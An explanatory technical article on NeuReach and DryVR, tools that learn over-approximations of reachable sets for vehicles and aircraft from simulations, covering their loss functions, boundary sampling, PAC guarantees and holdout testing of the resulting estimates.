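# NeuReach: learning reachable sets of dynamical systems from simulations

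## Reachable sets and how DryVR estimates them from simulations

NeuReach is a software tool that estimates which states a changing system, such as a car or an aircraft, can reach. It trains a neural network on simulated runs of the system. Dawei Sun and Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign published it in 2022. They wanted a quick answer to a common engineering question, which is where a system could be at a given later time if it starts within a known range of conditions.

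DryVR, an older tool from Mitra's group, addresses the same problem with simpler mathematics, and NeuReach is much easier to follow after seeing how DryVR works. Both are still in use. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) offers them as interchangeable engines in a framework for checking scenarios with several vehicles, though most of its reported examples use DryVR.

### A braking car

A car brakes towards a parked truck, slowing by a steady 5 metres per second every second. Its *state* at any moment consists of two numbers, its position along the road and its speed. If it starts at position 0 with a speed of 20 metres per second, it passes through a fixed sequence of states and stops after 40 metres. That sequence is a *trajectory*, and a *simulator* is a program that returns the trajectory from a given starting state.

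In practice nobody knows the starting state exactly. Suppose the position is between 0 and 2 metres and the speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second. All the states in those ranges form the *initial set*, written X0. Two seconds later the car is between 28 and 34 metres along the road, moving at between 9 and 11 metres per second. The states it can be in at that time form the *reachable set* at t = 2. A car that started faster from the same position is now farther along and still moving faster, so the reachable set is a slanted band inside the rectangle of those positions and speeds. The reachable sets for all times up to some limit make up the *reachtube*.

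The car is safe if its reachtube contains no unsafe states, which here are the states where the car has reached the truck. The worst start (2 metres, 21 metres per second) brings the car to rest at 46.1 metres, so if the truck stands at 50 metres, the car is safe from every possible start. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) studies a more realistic version with two or three cars in one lane. The initial set comes from the uncertain speeds and gaps, and a state is unsafe when two cars are less than 2 metres apart.

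Simulations alone cannot do this. If the truck is moved to 46 metres, a few starts do end in a collision, but only those in one corner of the initial set, with a position above 1.9 metres and a speed above 20.97 metres per second. These make up about 3 in 10,000 starts, so an engineer who ran a thousand simulations from random starts would miss all of them roughly three times out of four. More runs make a miss less likely, but untested starts always remain between the tested ones. Covering those requires a limit on how much the outcome from an untested start can differ from the outcome from a tested start nearby.

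### Why the tools settle for estimates

School algebra is enough to calculate the reachtube for a car with constant braking, but the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve it correctly for every system. Sun and Mitra point out that this is true even for some quite simple classes of model. When differential equations describe the system, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation defines the exact reachable sets, but solving it becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

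So the tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the system may still be safe, because those states may all be unreachable.

Many tools derive their over-approximations from the system's equations, but according to *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017), real control systems rarely come as equations. An automotive model is typically a mixture of simulation code, block diagrams, some differential equations and hand-made look-up tables, and extracting clean mathematics from it is usually infeasible. Such a simulator is a black box, meaning that an engineer can run it from any starting state but cannot do algebra on it, so equation-based tools cannot analyze it. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classes DryVR and NeuReach as "black-box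 statistical approaches" and notes that a user who has the equations could use a model-based method instead. That option seems worth checking first, since a set derived from equations does not depend on which runs were sampled.

### How DryVR learns a bound from simulations

DryVR treats a vehicle as a *hybrid system*, one that moves continuously within a mode, such as cruising or braking, and switches between modes. It assumes that the engineer wrote the switching rules but does not know the physics inside each mode. The engineer therefore supplies a graph of the modes, with a time window for each switch, and a simulator that takes a mode and a starting state. The graph has no loops and every window closes, so an analysis covers a limited time and a limited number of switches. In one benchmark, a car cruises towards a stopped car, and two separate sensor systems can trigger hard braking,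 one between 1 and 2 seconds after the start and the other between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds.

For each mode, DryVR then learns a *discrepancy function*, which bounds the distance between two trajectories at time t, given the distance between their starting states. By definition, the bound must also shrink to zero as the starting states come together. Otherwise, smaller initial sets would not necessarily give a tighter estimate of the reachable set.

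When the equations are available, one can derive such a bound, but the simplest method gives a loose one. Mitra's *Data-driven verification* course slides from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign give the example of a quantity that decays at twice its own value per second. After one second, the distance between two trajectories of this system falls to 0.14 times its original value. The textbook bound ignores the sign of the rate, so it allows the distance to grow to 7.4 times the original.

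DryVR has no equations to start from. It assumes that the bound has the form

|x1 − x2| K e^(γt)

and looks for suitable values of K and γ. Here x1 and x2 are the two starting states and |x1 − x2| is the distance between them. K is a constant factor, and γ is the rate at which the bound grows, or shrinks if γ is negative.

Fitting an exponential curve over a mass of data sounds awkward, but logarithms make it easy. Divide the distance at time t by the distance at the start, and call the result the stretch. The bound holds exactly when

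ln(stretch) ≤ γt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t, with slope γ and height ln K at t = 0. Each pair of simulated trajectories gives one point per recorded time, with time on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the stretch on the vertical. If two trajectories start 0.2 apart and are 0.3 apart after one second, the stretch is 1.5 and the point is at height 0.41. Learning a discrepancy function means finding a line that lies above all the points.

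Plenty of lines do, and most are uselessly high. Out of all those that clear the cloud, DryVR picks the one with the smallest value of γT + ln K, where T is the time limit. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Since γT + ln K is simply the height of the line at time T, the procedure makes the bound as tight as possible at the end of the run, and it may leave some slack earlier on. (In the emergency-braking article, Fan and colleagues describe a slightly different target, the area under the exponential curve over the whole run.)

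The line lies above every sampled point but may not lie above every unsampled one. Fan and colleagues prove that, with enough random samples, the line will probably lie above all but a small fraction of the unsampled points.

A single exponential can only rise or only fall, but real trajectories often spread out for a while and then draw together again. DryVR therefore offers a piecewise version, which cuts the time span into intervals and fits a separate γ to each. The exponent at time t is the sum of each completed interval's γ times its length, plus the current γ times the time since the current interval began. DryVR chooses the intervals automatically, making each as long as it can while keeping γ below 2, because in its developers' experience higher values gave very loose tubes. In their tests, the piecewise version gave a more precise tube for an engine-control model and made little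 difference elsewhere.

### From one trajectory to a tube

Once DryVR has K and γ, it can build a tube from a single simulation. Suppose the initial set is a ball of radius r, meaning all states within distance r of a centre. DryVR simulates the trajectory from the centre and, at each time t, surrounds the simulated state with a ball of radius r K e^(γt). If the discrepancy function is correct, every trajectory that starts in the initial set stays inside the tube formed by these balls.

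If r = 0.1, K = 1 and γ = 0.5, the tube's radius grows from 0.1 at the start to 0.1 × e^1, or about 0.27, at t = 2 and 0.1 × e^2, or about 0.74, at t = 4. If the trajectories converge after t = 2 at a rate of −0.25, the piecewise version gives an exponent of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at t = 4 and a radius of only about 0.16.

A ball has the same width in every direction, but the reachable set of the braking car was a slanted band. A ball large enough to contain that band also includes a lot of space that no car can reach. Some of the looseness in DryVR's estimates comes from the shape of the ball, regardless of how well DryVR fits K and γ.

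Suppose now that the unsafe states begin at a distance of 0.5 from the simulated trajectory at t = 4. The tube of radius 0.74 overlaps them, and this proves nothing either way. DryVR then splits the initial set into smaller pieces and repeats the work for each. With the same K and γ, a piece of radius 0.05 gives a tube of radius 0.37 around its own central trajectory, which may well stay clear. The full procedure has three possible results for a piece:

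- If the tube misses the unsafe states altogether, the piece is safe.
- If some portion of the tube lies wholly inside the unsafe states, the system is unsafe, and DryVR returns that portion as a counterexample.
- In any other case DryVR splits the piece again, and it can also narrow the time windows for switching.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least four of them when the state has two variables, and at least 256 when it has eight.

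Mode switches also make the estimate somewhat looser. The part of the cruising tube that falls within the switching window, including its excess over the true reachable set, becomes the initial set for braking, and DryVR learns a new discrepancy function from there. Even so, the 2017 benchmarks finished in minutes on a laptop. The engine-control model took 217 seconds and two rounds of refinement, while a lane-merging manoeuvre took 55 seconds with no refinement.

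Fan and colleagues prove that a "safe" verdict from DryVR is correct provided that every learned discrepancy function is a true one. The proof covers the widening, the splitting and the switching, but not the fitting of the discrepancy functions.

### How well the fits held up

The DryVR team separately tested how often learned discrepancy functions were correct, using dozens of modes with complicated, nonlinear behaviour. For each mode, they learned a function from a few randomly started trajectories, then simulated 1,000 new trajectories and checked the bound for every pair of them at every recorded time. The bound held at 96% of the points with more than 10 training trajectories, and at over 99.9% with more than 20.

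Twenty simulations is very few, which matters a great deal when the simulator is slow. But a success rate of 99.9% still allows about 50,000 violations, because a thousand trajectories make 499,500 pairs, and comparing each pair at 100 recorded times (the low end of what the team used) takes about 50 million checks. The success rate doesn't show whether the violations are scattered thinly or concentrated in one corner of the initial set, like the collisions in the truck example.

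This percentage also differs from the *error* of a reachable set, which is the probability that a randomly drawn state lies outside the estimate. The test compared pairs of trajectories, whereas a tube only has to bound each trajectory's distance from the central one. A bound can therefore fail for two trajectories on opposite sides of a tube even though the tube contains both.

### A new computation for every initial set

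In the emergency-braking study, Fan and colleagues mapped when two cars collide by dividing the starting gap into 10 small ranges and the reaction time into 17, then running DryVR on all 170 combinations. Each run took 3 to 5 seconds, and a map of this kind took between 5 and 30 minutes. That is acceptable for a design study, but too slow for a car that has to check its next manoeuvre against its current position several times a second.

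Sun and Mitra observe that existing tools, including DryVR, compute the reachtube from scratch for each new initial set, even when the system has not changed. They call this a missed opportunity to spread the computation over many uses.

A partial remedy within DryVR is to fit K and γ once, over a wide range of starting states, and reuse them. But the radius r K e^(γt) then depends only on the size of the initial set and the time, not on where the set lies. Two initial balls of the same size get tubes of the same width, even if trajectories stay close together in one region and spread apart in the other, so K and γ have to fit the region where they spread more. A *reachability function* takes the initial set itself and a time, and returns an estimate of the reachable set, so its estimate can be narrow in one region and wide in another. Sun and Mitra built NeuReach to learn such a function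 from simulations, once for each system.

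## How to train a reachability function with NeuReach

To use NeuReach, an engineer writes a short Python file that describes the system, then starts training with a single command. The file must contain five functions. NeuReach has no other information about the system, so the engineer makes most of the choices that determine what a result means when writing this file.

### The five functions

`sample_X0()` returns a random initial set. The engineer chooses a type of set that a few numbers can describe, such as balls (a centre and a radius) or boxes (a centre and a half-width for each variable), and a distribution over those numbers. For a jet-engine model with two state variables, Sun and Mitra used balls, drawing each centre coordinate uniformly from 0.3 to 1.3 and the radius uniformly from 0 to 0.5. The trained function is only good for sets like these. If a user enters a ball of radius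 0.8, the network still returns an ellipse without warning, even though it was not trained on balls that large.

`sample_t()` returns a random time. In the published tests, it chose uniformly from the simulator's time steps up to the time limit. The error is a probability over both times and starting states, so a brief failure adds little to it. An estimate that missed every trajectory during the same 0.2 seconds of a 20-second run would have an error of 1%. An engineer who cares most about one moment, such as the bottom of an aircraft's dive, can sample more times around it, but the error is then measured over that mix of times.

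`sample_x0(X0)` takes an initial set and returns a random starting state from it. How it samples deserves the most care. In the truck example, about 3 in 10,000 starts drawn uniformly ended in a collision, so an estimate could leave out every collision and still have a tiny error. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that an estimate can miss very little probability and still leave out a region that is thin, or far from everything the estimate contains. Ruling this out requires several conditions, including that the sampling density is at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set. Even then, in the worst case, halving the permitted distance between the estimate and the true set takes roughly 256 times as many samples when the state has eight variables.

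`simulate(x0)` takes a starting state and returns the states at a list of times, which must include every time that `sample_t()` can produce. It must be deterministic. It can leave out variables that aren't needed. For example, Sun and Mitra returned only the airspeed and altitude when they tested NeuReach on a model of an F-16 fighter with 16 state variables, from *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018). NeuReach learns only from the simulator, so any difference between the simulator and the real aircraft carries over into the estimate.

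`get_init_center(X0)` returns the mean of the starting states that `sample_x0(X0)` draws. For a ball or box sampled uniformly, this is the geometric centre. If the sampling favours one side, the mean moves towards that side, and the centre of every estimate moves with it.

Sun and Mitra also allow a sixth function, which supplies a mean and a standard deviation for rescaling the numbers that describe the initial set. The rescaling can make training easier and does not change the problem.

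### The ellipsoid

For a given initial set and time, the estimate is an *ellipsoid*, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. In two dimensions it is an ellipse. It contains every state x for which

‖C(x − c)‖ ≤ 1.

Here c is the centre of the ellipsoid, C is a square matrix with one row and one column per state variable, and the double bars stand for length. Subtracting c from a state gives its offset from the centre, and g is the length of that offset after multiplying it by C. The state is inside the ellipsoid if g is at most 1.

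For example, the matrix C = diag(2, 4) doubles the first coordinate and quadruples the second. An offset of 0.5 along the first axis or 0.25 along the second has length 1 after multiplication by C. The ellipse therefore has half-axes of 0.5 and 0.25 and an area of π × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.39.

A diagonal matrix C gives an ellipse aligned with the axes. If C has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the ellipse can tilt, which suits the slanted band of the braking car. Two seconds after the start, that band has an area of 4 in the units of the example. The smallest ellipse that covers it has an area of about 6.3, while the smallest covering circle with the same centre has an area of about 31.

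The centre c is the state at time t on a simulated trajectory that starts from the middle of the initial set, just as a DryVR tube follows a central trajectory. The neural network supplies only C, so using a trained reachability function still requires running the simulator once for each new initial set. That run gives the centres for all times, so a complete reachtube takes one simulation, plus a quick network evaluation for each time step.

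The network is small. Its inputs are the time and the numbers that describe the initial set. By default it has two layers of 64 neurons and a final layer with one neuron for each entry of C, so it has four outputs when the estimate covers two state variables and 64 when it covers eight. For initial balls in the plane, a fully connected network of this size has about 4,700 adjustable weights.

### The training data

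By default, NeuReach draws 100 initial sets, 10 starting states from each set, and 100 times for each of the resulting trajectories. This gives 100,000 samples from 1,000 simulations, because a single run supplies the states for all 100 of its times. The central trajectories add one run per initial set, or 100 more. (The command-line options for the first two numbers are `N_X0` and `N_x0`, which are easy to mix up.)

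The hundred thousand samples come from only 100 initial sets, and the network has to generalise from those to all the others. In the jet-engine test, each initial set is a ball described by three numbers, and 100 examples cover that range reasonably well. In the main F-16 test, each initial set is a box in six variables, which takes 12 numbers to describe, so 100 examples cover the range very sparsely. Sun and Mitra used the same defaults for both tests. With a complicated family of initial sets, `N_X0` is probably the first setting to raise, and lowering `N_x0` at the same time would limit the number of simulations.

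### The loss function

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. NeuReach's loss has two terms, one for states that fall outside their ellipsoids and one for the size of the ellipsoids.

The first term is a *hinge loss*. For each sample, NeuReach computes g and adds a penalty of

max{0, (g − 1)/α + 1},

where α is 0.001 by default. The penalty is zero as long as g is below 0.999. It reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid and then rises by 1 for every further 0.001.

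Let C = diag(2, 4), and suppose a sampled state is offset from the centre by (0.3, 0.1). Multiplying the offset by C gives (0.6, 0.4), which has length 0.72, so the state is well inside and has no penalty. An offset of (0.45, 0.15) becomes (0.9, 0.6), which has length 1.08, so that state is only slightly outside, but its penalty is about 83.

NeuReach trains with a hinge loss, which falls steadily as a missed state gets closer to the ellipsoid, rather than with a count of the misses. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and each one usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. The hinge loss is also never smaller than the count, since every miss adds more than 1 to the loss, and Sun and Mitra use this fact to prove their probabilistic guarantee.

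On its own, however, the hinge loss has a useless solution. A network that always returned an enormous ellipsoid would never miss anything. The second term prevents this by adding

−λ log det(CᵀC),

where λ is 0.03 by default and det is the determinant, a single number that measures how much a matrix expands volumes. The volume of the ellipsoid is inversely proportional to the determinant of C, so this term falls as the ellipsoid shrinks. Without the hinge loss, training would shrink every ellipsoid towards nothing.

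Because the loss uses the logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume, halving the volume lowers the loss by the same amount whether the ellipsoid is large or small, so training tightens the narrow parts of a reachtube as well as the wide ones. Sun and Mitra took the idea from a method by Devonport and Arcak that fits one reachable set to one initial set. *DaDRA* (2021), a paper on a Python library for such methods, describes how that method minimises a similar logarithm while requiring every sampled state to lie inside the set. NeuReach replaces this requirement with a penalty, so a trained function can miss some of its training samples.

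Doubling both half-axes of an ellipse makes its area four times as large, and at the default λ it raises the second term by 0.03 × ln 16, or about 0.083. One miss with a penalty of 83 per thousand samples raises the average hinge loss by the same amount. At the default settings, one slight miss in a thousand is therefore about as bad as an ellipse with four times the necessary area. With λ at 0.3, it would take ten such misses in a thousand to justify the larger ellipse. Raising λ thus produces smaller ellipsoids and more misses, as Sun and Mitra also found in their tests.

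Training does not take unsafe states into account. A trajectory that leaves the ellipsoid toward the parked truck adds the same loss as one that leaves it on the opposite side with the same g. An engineer who wants extra protection on the dangerous side has to sample more initial states whose trajectories lead there.

NeuReach then minimises the loss by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It makes 30 passes through the data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.01. It saves the trained network to a file, and a second command prints the average volume and error for an evaluation data set. In the *Verse Library*, DryVR is the default and NeuReach needs an extra download.

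### Sampling only the boundary

In all of their tests, Sun and Mitra drew the starting states only from the boundary of the initial set, which was the surface of a ball or the faces of a box. They did this to get more out of each simulation, relying on a result from *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* (2016). If a system follows ordinary differential equations, which give the rate of change of every state variable from the current state, the trajectories that start on the boundary of the initial set end on the boundary of the reachable set and together cover that whole boundary.

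This is because two trajectories of such a system can never reach the same state at the same time, and running the equations backwards from any state recovers the start. The initial set may bend and stretch over time, but it cannot tear or fold over itself. A map that moves a set this way is called a homeomorphism. An ellipsoid has no holes, so one that contains the whole boundary of the reachable set also contains everything inside it.

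Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. In one example, they divided a square of inputs into 10,000 pieces to analyse all of it, but needed only 400 to analyse its boundary. For random sampling, using only the boundary helps most when there are few variables, because in higher dimensions more of the samples fall near the boundary anyway. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of uniformly drawn points in a two-dimensional ball and 57% in an eight-dimensional one.

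The argument holds only if the ellipsoid contains the entire boundary. A trained ellipsoid will often miss a small part of the boundary, and the result then can't be used to calculate how many trajectories from the interior also fall outside the ellipsoid.

A more serious difficulty arises when only some of the state variables are uncertain. The next two examples are reasoned from the definitions and are not published findings. Suppose a system has two state variables, x, which stays constant, and y, which changes at the rate 1 − x². At the start, x is between −1 and 1, and y is exactly 0. After one second, y is still 0 on the trajectories that start at x = −1 and x = 1, but it has reached 1 on the trajectory that starts at x = 0. Sampling only the endpoints of the range would therefore miss the highest reachable value of y.

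This does not contradict the theorem, because the initial set is a line segment in the x-y plane. The segment has no interior in that plane, so every point on it is a boundary point, and applying the theorem correctly would require sampling the whole segment.

The mistake would do no harm here, because NeuReach centres the ellipse on the trajectory from the middle, at (0, 1). An ellipse is symmetric about its centre, and any ellipse centred there that contains both endpoints also contains all the states in between. The mistake would matter if y changed at the rate x − x³ instead. After one second, the trajectories from the endpoints and the middle are all at y = 0, but one from x = 0.58 is at y = 0.38 and one from x = −0.58 is at y = −0.38. The sampled states for this initial set all lie on a horizontal line, so the size term favours an ever flatter ellipse, which misses nearly the whole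 reachable set. A test that drew its starts from the same two endpoints would show an error of zero.

The same question arises in the F-16 test, where Sun and Mitra varied six of the 16 state variables (airspeed, angle of attack, roll, yaw, pitch rate and altitude). Each initial set is therefore a six-dimensional box in a 16-dimensional space. Every point of such a box is a boundary point, so the theorem does not justify sampling only its faces.

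Boundary sampling might still work for the F-16 estimate, which covers only two variables. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* that it can work with more inputs than outputs if the map from inputs to outputs is continuous and *open*, meaning it turns every open region of inputs into an open region of outputs. A smooth map is open if, from every input, small changes to the inputs can move the outputs in any direction. Sun and Mitra do not report checking this for the F-16. It seems plausible for altitude, since an aircraft that starts slightly higher should stay slightly higher, but airspeed is harder to guess.

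The smoothness condition is also in doubt. According to Heidlauf and colleagues, the F-16 equations are not smooth, partly because they use look-up tables and partly because the engine behaves differently above 70% throttle, where the afterburner comes on. The autopilot also works in stages, first rolling the wings level and then pulling the nose up.

Mode switches can break the assumption behind boundary sampling even when every state variable is uncertain, because they may send different initial states to the same state or separate initial states that were close together. Liang and colleagues give an example of such a failure with a small neural network with two inputs and two outputs, where part of the boundary of the output set comes from inputs in the interior.

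Users write `sample_x0(X0)` themselves, so they can easily draw some starts from the interior, though this leaves fewer on the boundary. Those who prefer to train on the boundary can still simulate a few hundred interior starts afterwards and count how many leave their ellipsoids. When y changes at the rate x − x³, almost any interior start would leave its ellipsoid.

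## What the probabilistic guarantee says and how to check it

Sun and Mitra prove a theorem that bounds the error of a trained reachability function without further simulations. Under this PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the error is below a stated bound with high probability over the training samples. At NeuReach's default settings, however, the bound is far above 100%, so a user who wants a meaningful number has to test the trained function on new simulations, which requires only elementary statistics.

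### The theorem

For any ε above zero, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²),

error ≤ training loss + (12/α) L √(p/N) + ε.

Here N is the number of training samples, p is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and α is the hinge-loss setting, 0.001 by default.

The training loss is the average hinge penalty, with each penalty capped at 1. A missed state counts as 1 and a state well inside its ellipsoid counts as 0, so the loss is close to the fraction of training samples that the ellipsoids miss.

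The middle term accounts for overfitting. A network with many weights can fit its training samples closely and still do badly on others, so the term grows with p and shrinks as N increases. L is a Lipschitz constant for g, the number that determines whether a state is inside its ellipsoid. If the weights move by a distance d, g changes by at most Ld.

The last term, ε, covers an unlucky draw of training samples. With 100,000 independent samples, an ε of 0.0062 is enough for 99.9% confidence.

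### How the proof works

Training chooses the weights using the samples, so a low loss on those samples is weak evidence of a low loss over the whole distribution. Sun and Mitra therefore bound the largest gap that any network training could have produced might have between its average loss on the samples and its average loss over the distribution.

They do this with *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. Dekel and Huang (2011), in *Linear Hypothesis Classes*, explain it by randomly splitting the samples into two groups. The complexity is high if, for a typical split, some function in the family has much higher losses on one group than on the other. The expected size of the largest gap between the groups is at most twice the complexity.

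The *contraction lemma* then removes the hinge loss from the problem. Applying the hinge to g raises the complexity at most in proportion to the hinge's steepness, which is 1/α, or 1,000. A standard result bounds the complexity of g itself by 3L√(p/N). Multiplying these factors, with another factor of 2 from the lemma, gives the middle term.

The value of ε comes from *McDiarmid's inequality*. If no single sample can change an average by much, the average is unlikely to be far from its expected value. Because each penalty is capped, one sample can change the average loss by at most 1/N.

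### The bound at the default settings

Sun and Mitra do not evaluate their bound. The figures below come from putting their default settings into the formula and are not published results.

For initial balls in the plane, p is 4,740 and N is 100,000, so the middle term is 12,000 × L × 0.218, or about 2,600 L. The error is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless L is below about 0.0004.

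L cannot be that small. The last layer of the network adds an adjustable number directly to each of the four entries of the matrix C. If a state is 0.5 from the centre of its ellipsoid, moving these four numbers by a distance of 1 can change g by 0.5, so L is at least 0.5. The jet-engine test used initial balls with radii up to 0.5, so the middle term is at least 1,300.

More data would not help in practice, because reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take about 7 × 10^15 samples if L were 1. Raising α reduces the middle term but increases the training loss, because the hinge then penalises states well inside the ellipsoid. At α = 1, a state with g = 0.7 adds 0.7 to the loss even though the ellipsoid contains it.

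The theorem also assumes independent samples. NeuReach's samples come from only 1,000 trajectories and 100 initial sets, and samples from the same set tend to be hits or misses together. Treating each initial set as one draw restores independence but reduces N to 100. The middle term then becomes 32 times as large, and ε alone must be about 0.19 for 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee also needs a limit on the size of the weights. Sarkar, in *Uniform Law of Large Numbers*, proves a complexity bound of the same form, L√(p/N) times a constant, for parameters inside a ball of radius 1, and a larger ball gives a larger bound. Sun and Mitra do not state any limit, and a vector of 4,740 weights with a typical size of 0.1 is already about 7 from the origin, well outside a ball of radius 1. Without a limit, L would not be finite, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer grows with the weights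 in the other layers.

The theorem is still useful. Sun and Mitra say they derived it to justify their design, and it supports using the hinge loss in place of a count of misses. It also shows how the guarantee improves with data, since four times as many independent samples halve the middle term. Sun and Mitra derive no bound on how loose the ellipsoids are, because they cared more about correct safety verdicts than about efficiency.

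### DryVR's guarantee

DryVR fits two numbers, γ and ln K, so its guarantee needs far fewer samples. Each sample is one point, from a random pair of trajectories at a random time. Fan and colleagues state that if DryVR draws at least

(1/ε) ln(1/δ)

points independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted line fails for less than a fraction ε of all points. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 691 points.

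If a line fails for more than 1% of points, the chance that 691 random points all avoid the region where it fails is below 0.99^691, which is less than 0.001. This proof is correct for a line chosen in advance, but DryVR chooses its line after seeing the points, so that it clears them all.

*Scenario optimization* closes this gap. It gives guarantees for the solutions of convex optimisation problems, including linear programs like DryVR's, whose constraints come from random samples. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give a general formula for it. With two adjustable numbers and no violated constraints, k samples are enough if

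(1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^(k−1) ≤ δ.

This takes 920 points for the same ε and δ, so the flaw in the proof raises the number of samples needed by about a third and has little other effect.

Independence is harder to achieve because each point needs its own pair of trajectories, so 920 points take 1,840 simulations. Twenty trajectories form 190 pairs, which give 19,000 points at 100 time steps, but these points are far from independent. The case for using only 20 simulations therefore depends on the DryVR team's experiments.

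This guarantee is also weaker than what DryVR's safety theorem requires, which is that every learned discrepancy function be a true one. A line that fails for 0.5% of points satisfies the guarantee but is not a true discrepancy function. The two results together therefore do not give the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong.

### Testing on new samples

Fan and colleagues' short argument is valid for anything fixed before the samples are drawn, including a trained neural network. The *holdout method* is based on this idea. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method for all kinds of estimated reachable sets.

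To apply it to NeuReach, an engineer finishes training and then draws M new samples, each with its own initial set, starting state and time. Suppose the ellipsoids miss k of them. The number of misses behaves like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the unknown error. The upper bound on the error is the largest value of e for which

P(at most k heads in M tosses, each with chance e) ≥ β.

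The bound then holds with confidence 1 − β. For example, if 10 of 10,000 samples are misses, the measured error is 0.1%, and the true error is at most about 0.24% with 99.9% confidence. If there are no misses in M samples, the bound is roughly ln(1/β)/M, so 691 samples without a miss give a bound of 1% at the same confidence.

This calculation does not depend on the number of weights, the Lipschitz constant or α. The bound is also almost exactly as tight as possible, since it fails in a fraction β of cases and no fewer.

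Most of the computation is simulation. Ten thousand independent samples take 20,000 runs, because every new initial set also needs its own central run. Taking many samples from a few initial sets takes fewer runs, but the samples are no longer independent, so the formula does not apply. An engineer who only cares about one initial set can keep that set fixed and draw only the starting states and times at random. This needs only one central run, but the bound applies to that set alone.

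The test samples must also be separate from those used for training or choosing settings. Someone who changes λ after seeing the test result needs a new test set. But the test distribution can differ from the training distribution, so a user who trained on the boundary can still obtain a bound for the whole initial set.

Holding out simulations for testing leaves fewer for training, which matters when simulations are scarce. In their 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues split 3,000 simulations of a Duffing oscillator, a system that can behave chaotically. With 1,500 for training and 1,500 for testing, they obtained a bound of 1.8% at a confidence of one minus a billionth. With 10 for testing, the bound was 87%. An older method fits to all 3,000 simulations and then checks what happens when it leaves each one out. It gave a bound of 3.5% and took 22 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 seconds for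 the holdout method.

### Counting whole trajectories

The error is an average over initial sets, starting states and times, so even its exact value wouldn't show how the errors are distributed. In the main F-16 test, where each run has 600 time steps, NeuReach had an error of about 2.5%. An error of 2.5% could mean that one trajectory in 40 is outside the reachtube the whole time. It could also mean that every trajectory leaves the tube for 15 steps, so none stays inside from start to finish. Or the tubes could fail completely for one initial set in 40 and have no errors for the rest.

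Counting whole trajectories is usually better for a safety check. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use the probability that a new trajectory is outside its estimated set at one or more time steps. With 600 steps and an error of 2.5%, this probability can be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

The holdout method can directly bound the fraction of trajectories that leave the tube at any time step. For a fixed initial set, the engineer simulates trajectories from 1,000 random starts and counts how many leave the tube. If none do, then at most 0.69% of all trajectories from that set leave it, with 99.9% confidence. This takes 1,001 simulations, fewer than NeuReach's default training run. The bound covers only the recorded time steps, so these must be close enough together that nothing important happens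 between them.

### Resizing the ellipsoids

If a test finds too many misses, *conformal prediction* can use new samples to resize the ellipsoids without retraining. For NeuReach, the obvious score for a sample is g, which is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid. To aim for an error of 1% with 999 samples, an engineer would sort the scores and take the 990th smallest. If this is 1.08, making every ellipsoid 8% longer in each direction gives an error of at most 1% on average.

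That average is over many repetitions of the whole procedure. After a single repetition, the error could easily be 1.3%. To be 99.9% confident that it is at most 1%, the engineer has to use the second-largest of the 999 scores instead of the 990th smallest. Scenario optimization with one adjustable number, the size, leads to the same choice. Scenario optimization can't be applied in this way to the training itself, because fitting a neural network is not a convex problem.

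A conformal guarantee for a given number of misses is valid only if that number is fixed before the misses are counted. Dietrich and colleagues find that earlier work on neural reachable tubes set it afterwards. Their correction allows for every possible count, so it gives a weaker bound than the holdout method. The bounds were 2.8% against 2.3% in a test with 1,500 samples, and 0.84% against 0.73% with 15,000. They recommend the holdout method for measuring the error of a finished estimate. For resizing a poor estimate, they recommend scenario optimization, because it needs fewer samples than conformal prediction for a guarantee of this kind.

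### When the real trajectories differ from the test

All these bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the test samples, and real trajectories may follow a different one.

Pantazis and Chong obtain a bound for this case by fitting their sets to deliberately perturbed trajectories. If the sets allow for perturbations up to a margin m, and the new distribution is within a *Wasserstein distance* μ of the old one, the probability of leaving the tube rises by at most μ/m. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance between trajectories when the two distributions are paired as closely as possible. A margin of 0.5 and a distance of 0.01 would add at most 2 percentage points.

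Similar reasoning works for a fixed NeuReach tube, though nobody appears to have published it. If a new trajectory leaves the tube, either its partner came within m of leaving, or the two are more than m apart. Pairs that far apart make up at most a fraction μ/m of the total. An engineer could therefore count every test trajectory that comes within m of leaving as a miss, and add μ/m to the resulting bound. Finding a credible value for μ is the hard part, and it requires data from the real system.

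### From missed probability to missed distance

Liu and colleagues also work out how small the error must be to rule out misses far from the estimate. Suppose the initial set is a ball of radius R in n dimensions, with starts drawn uniformly from it, and the system can stretch distances by a factor of at most G by the time in question. Then the reachable states within a distance r of any given reachable state have a total probability of at least

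(r / 2GR)^n.

If the error at that time is below this value, every reachable state is within r of the estimate.

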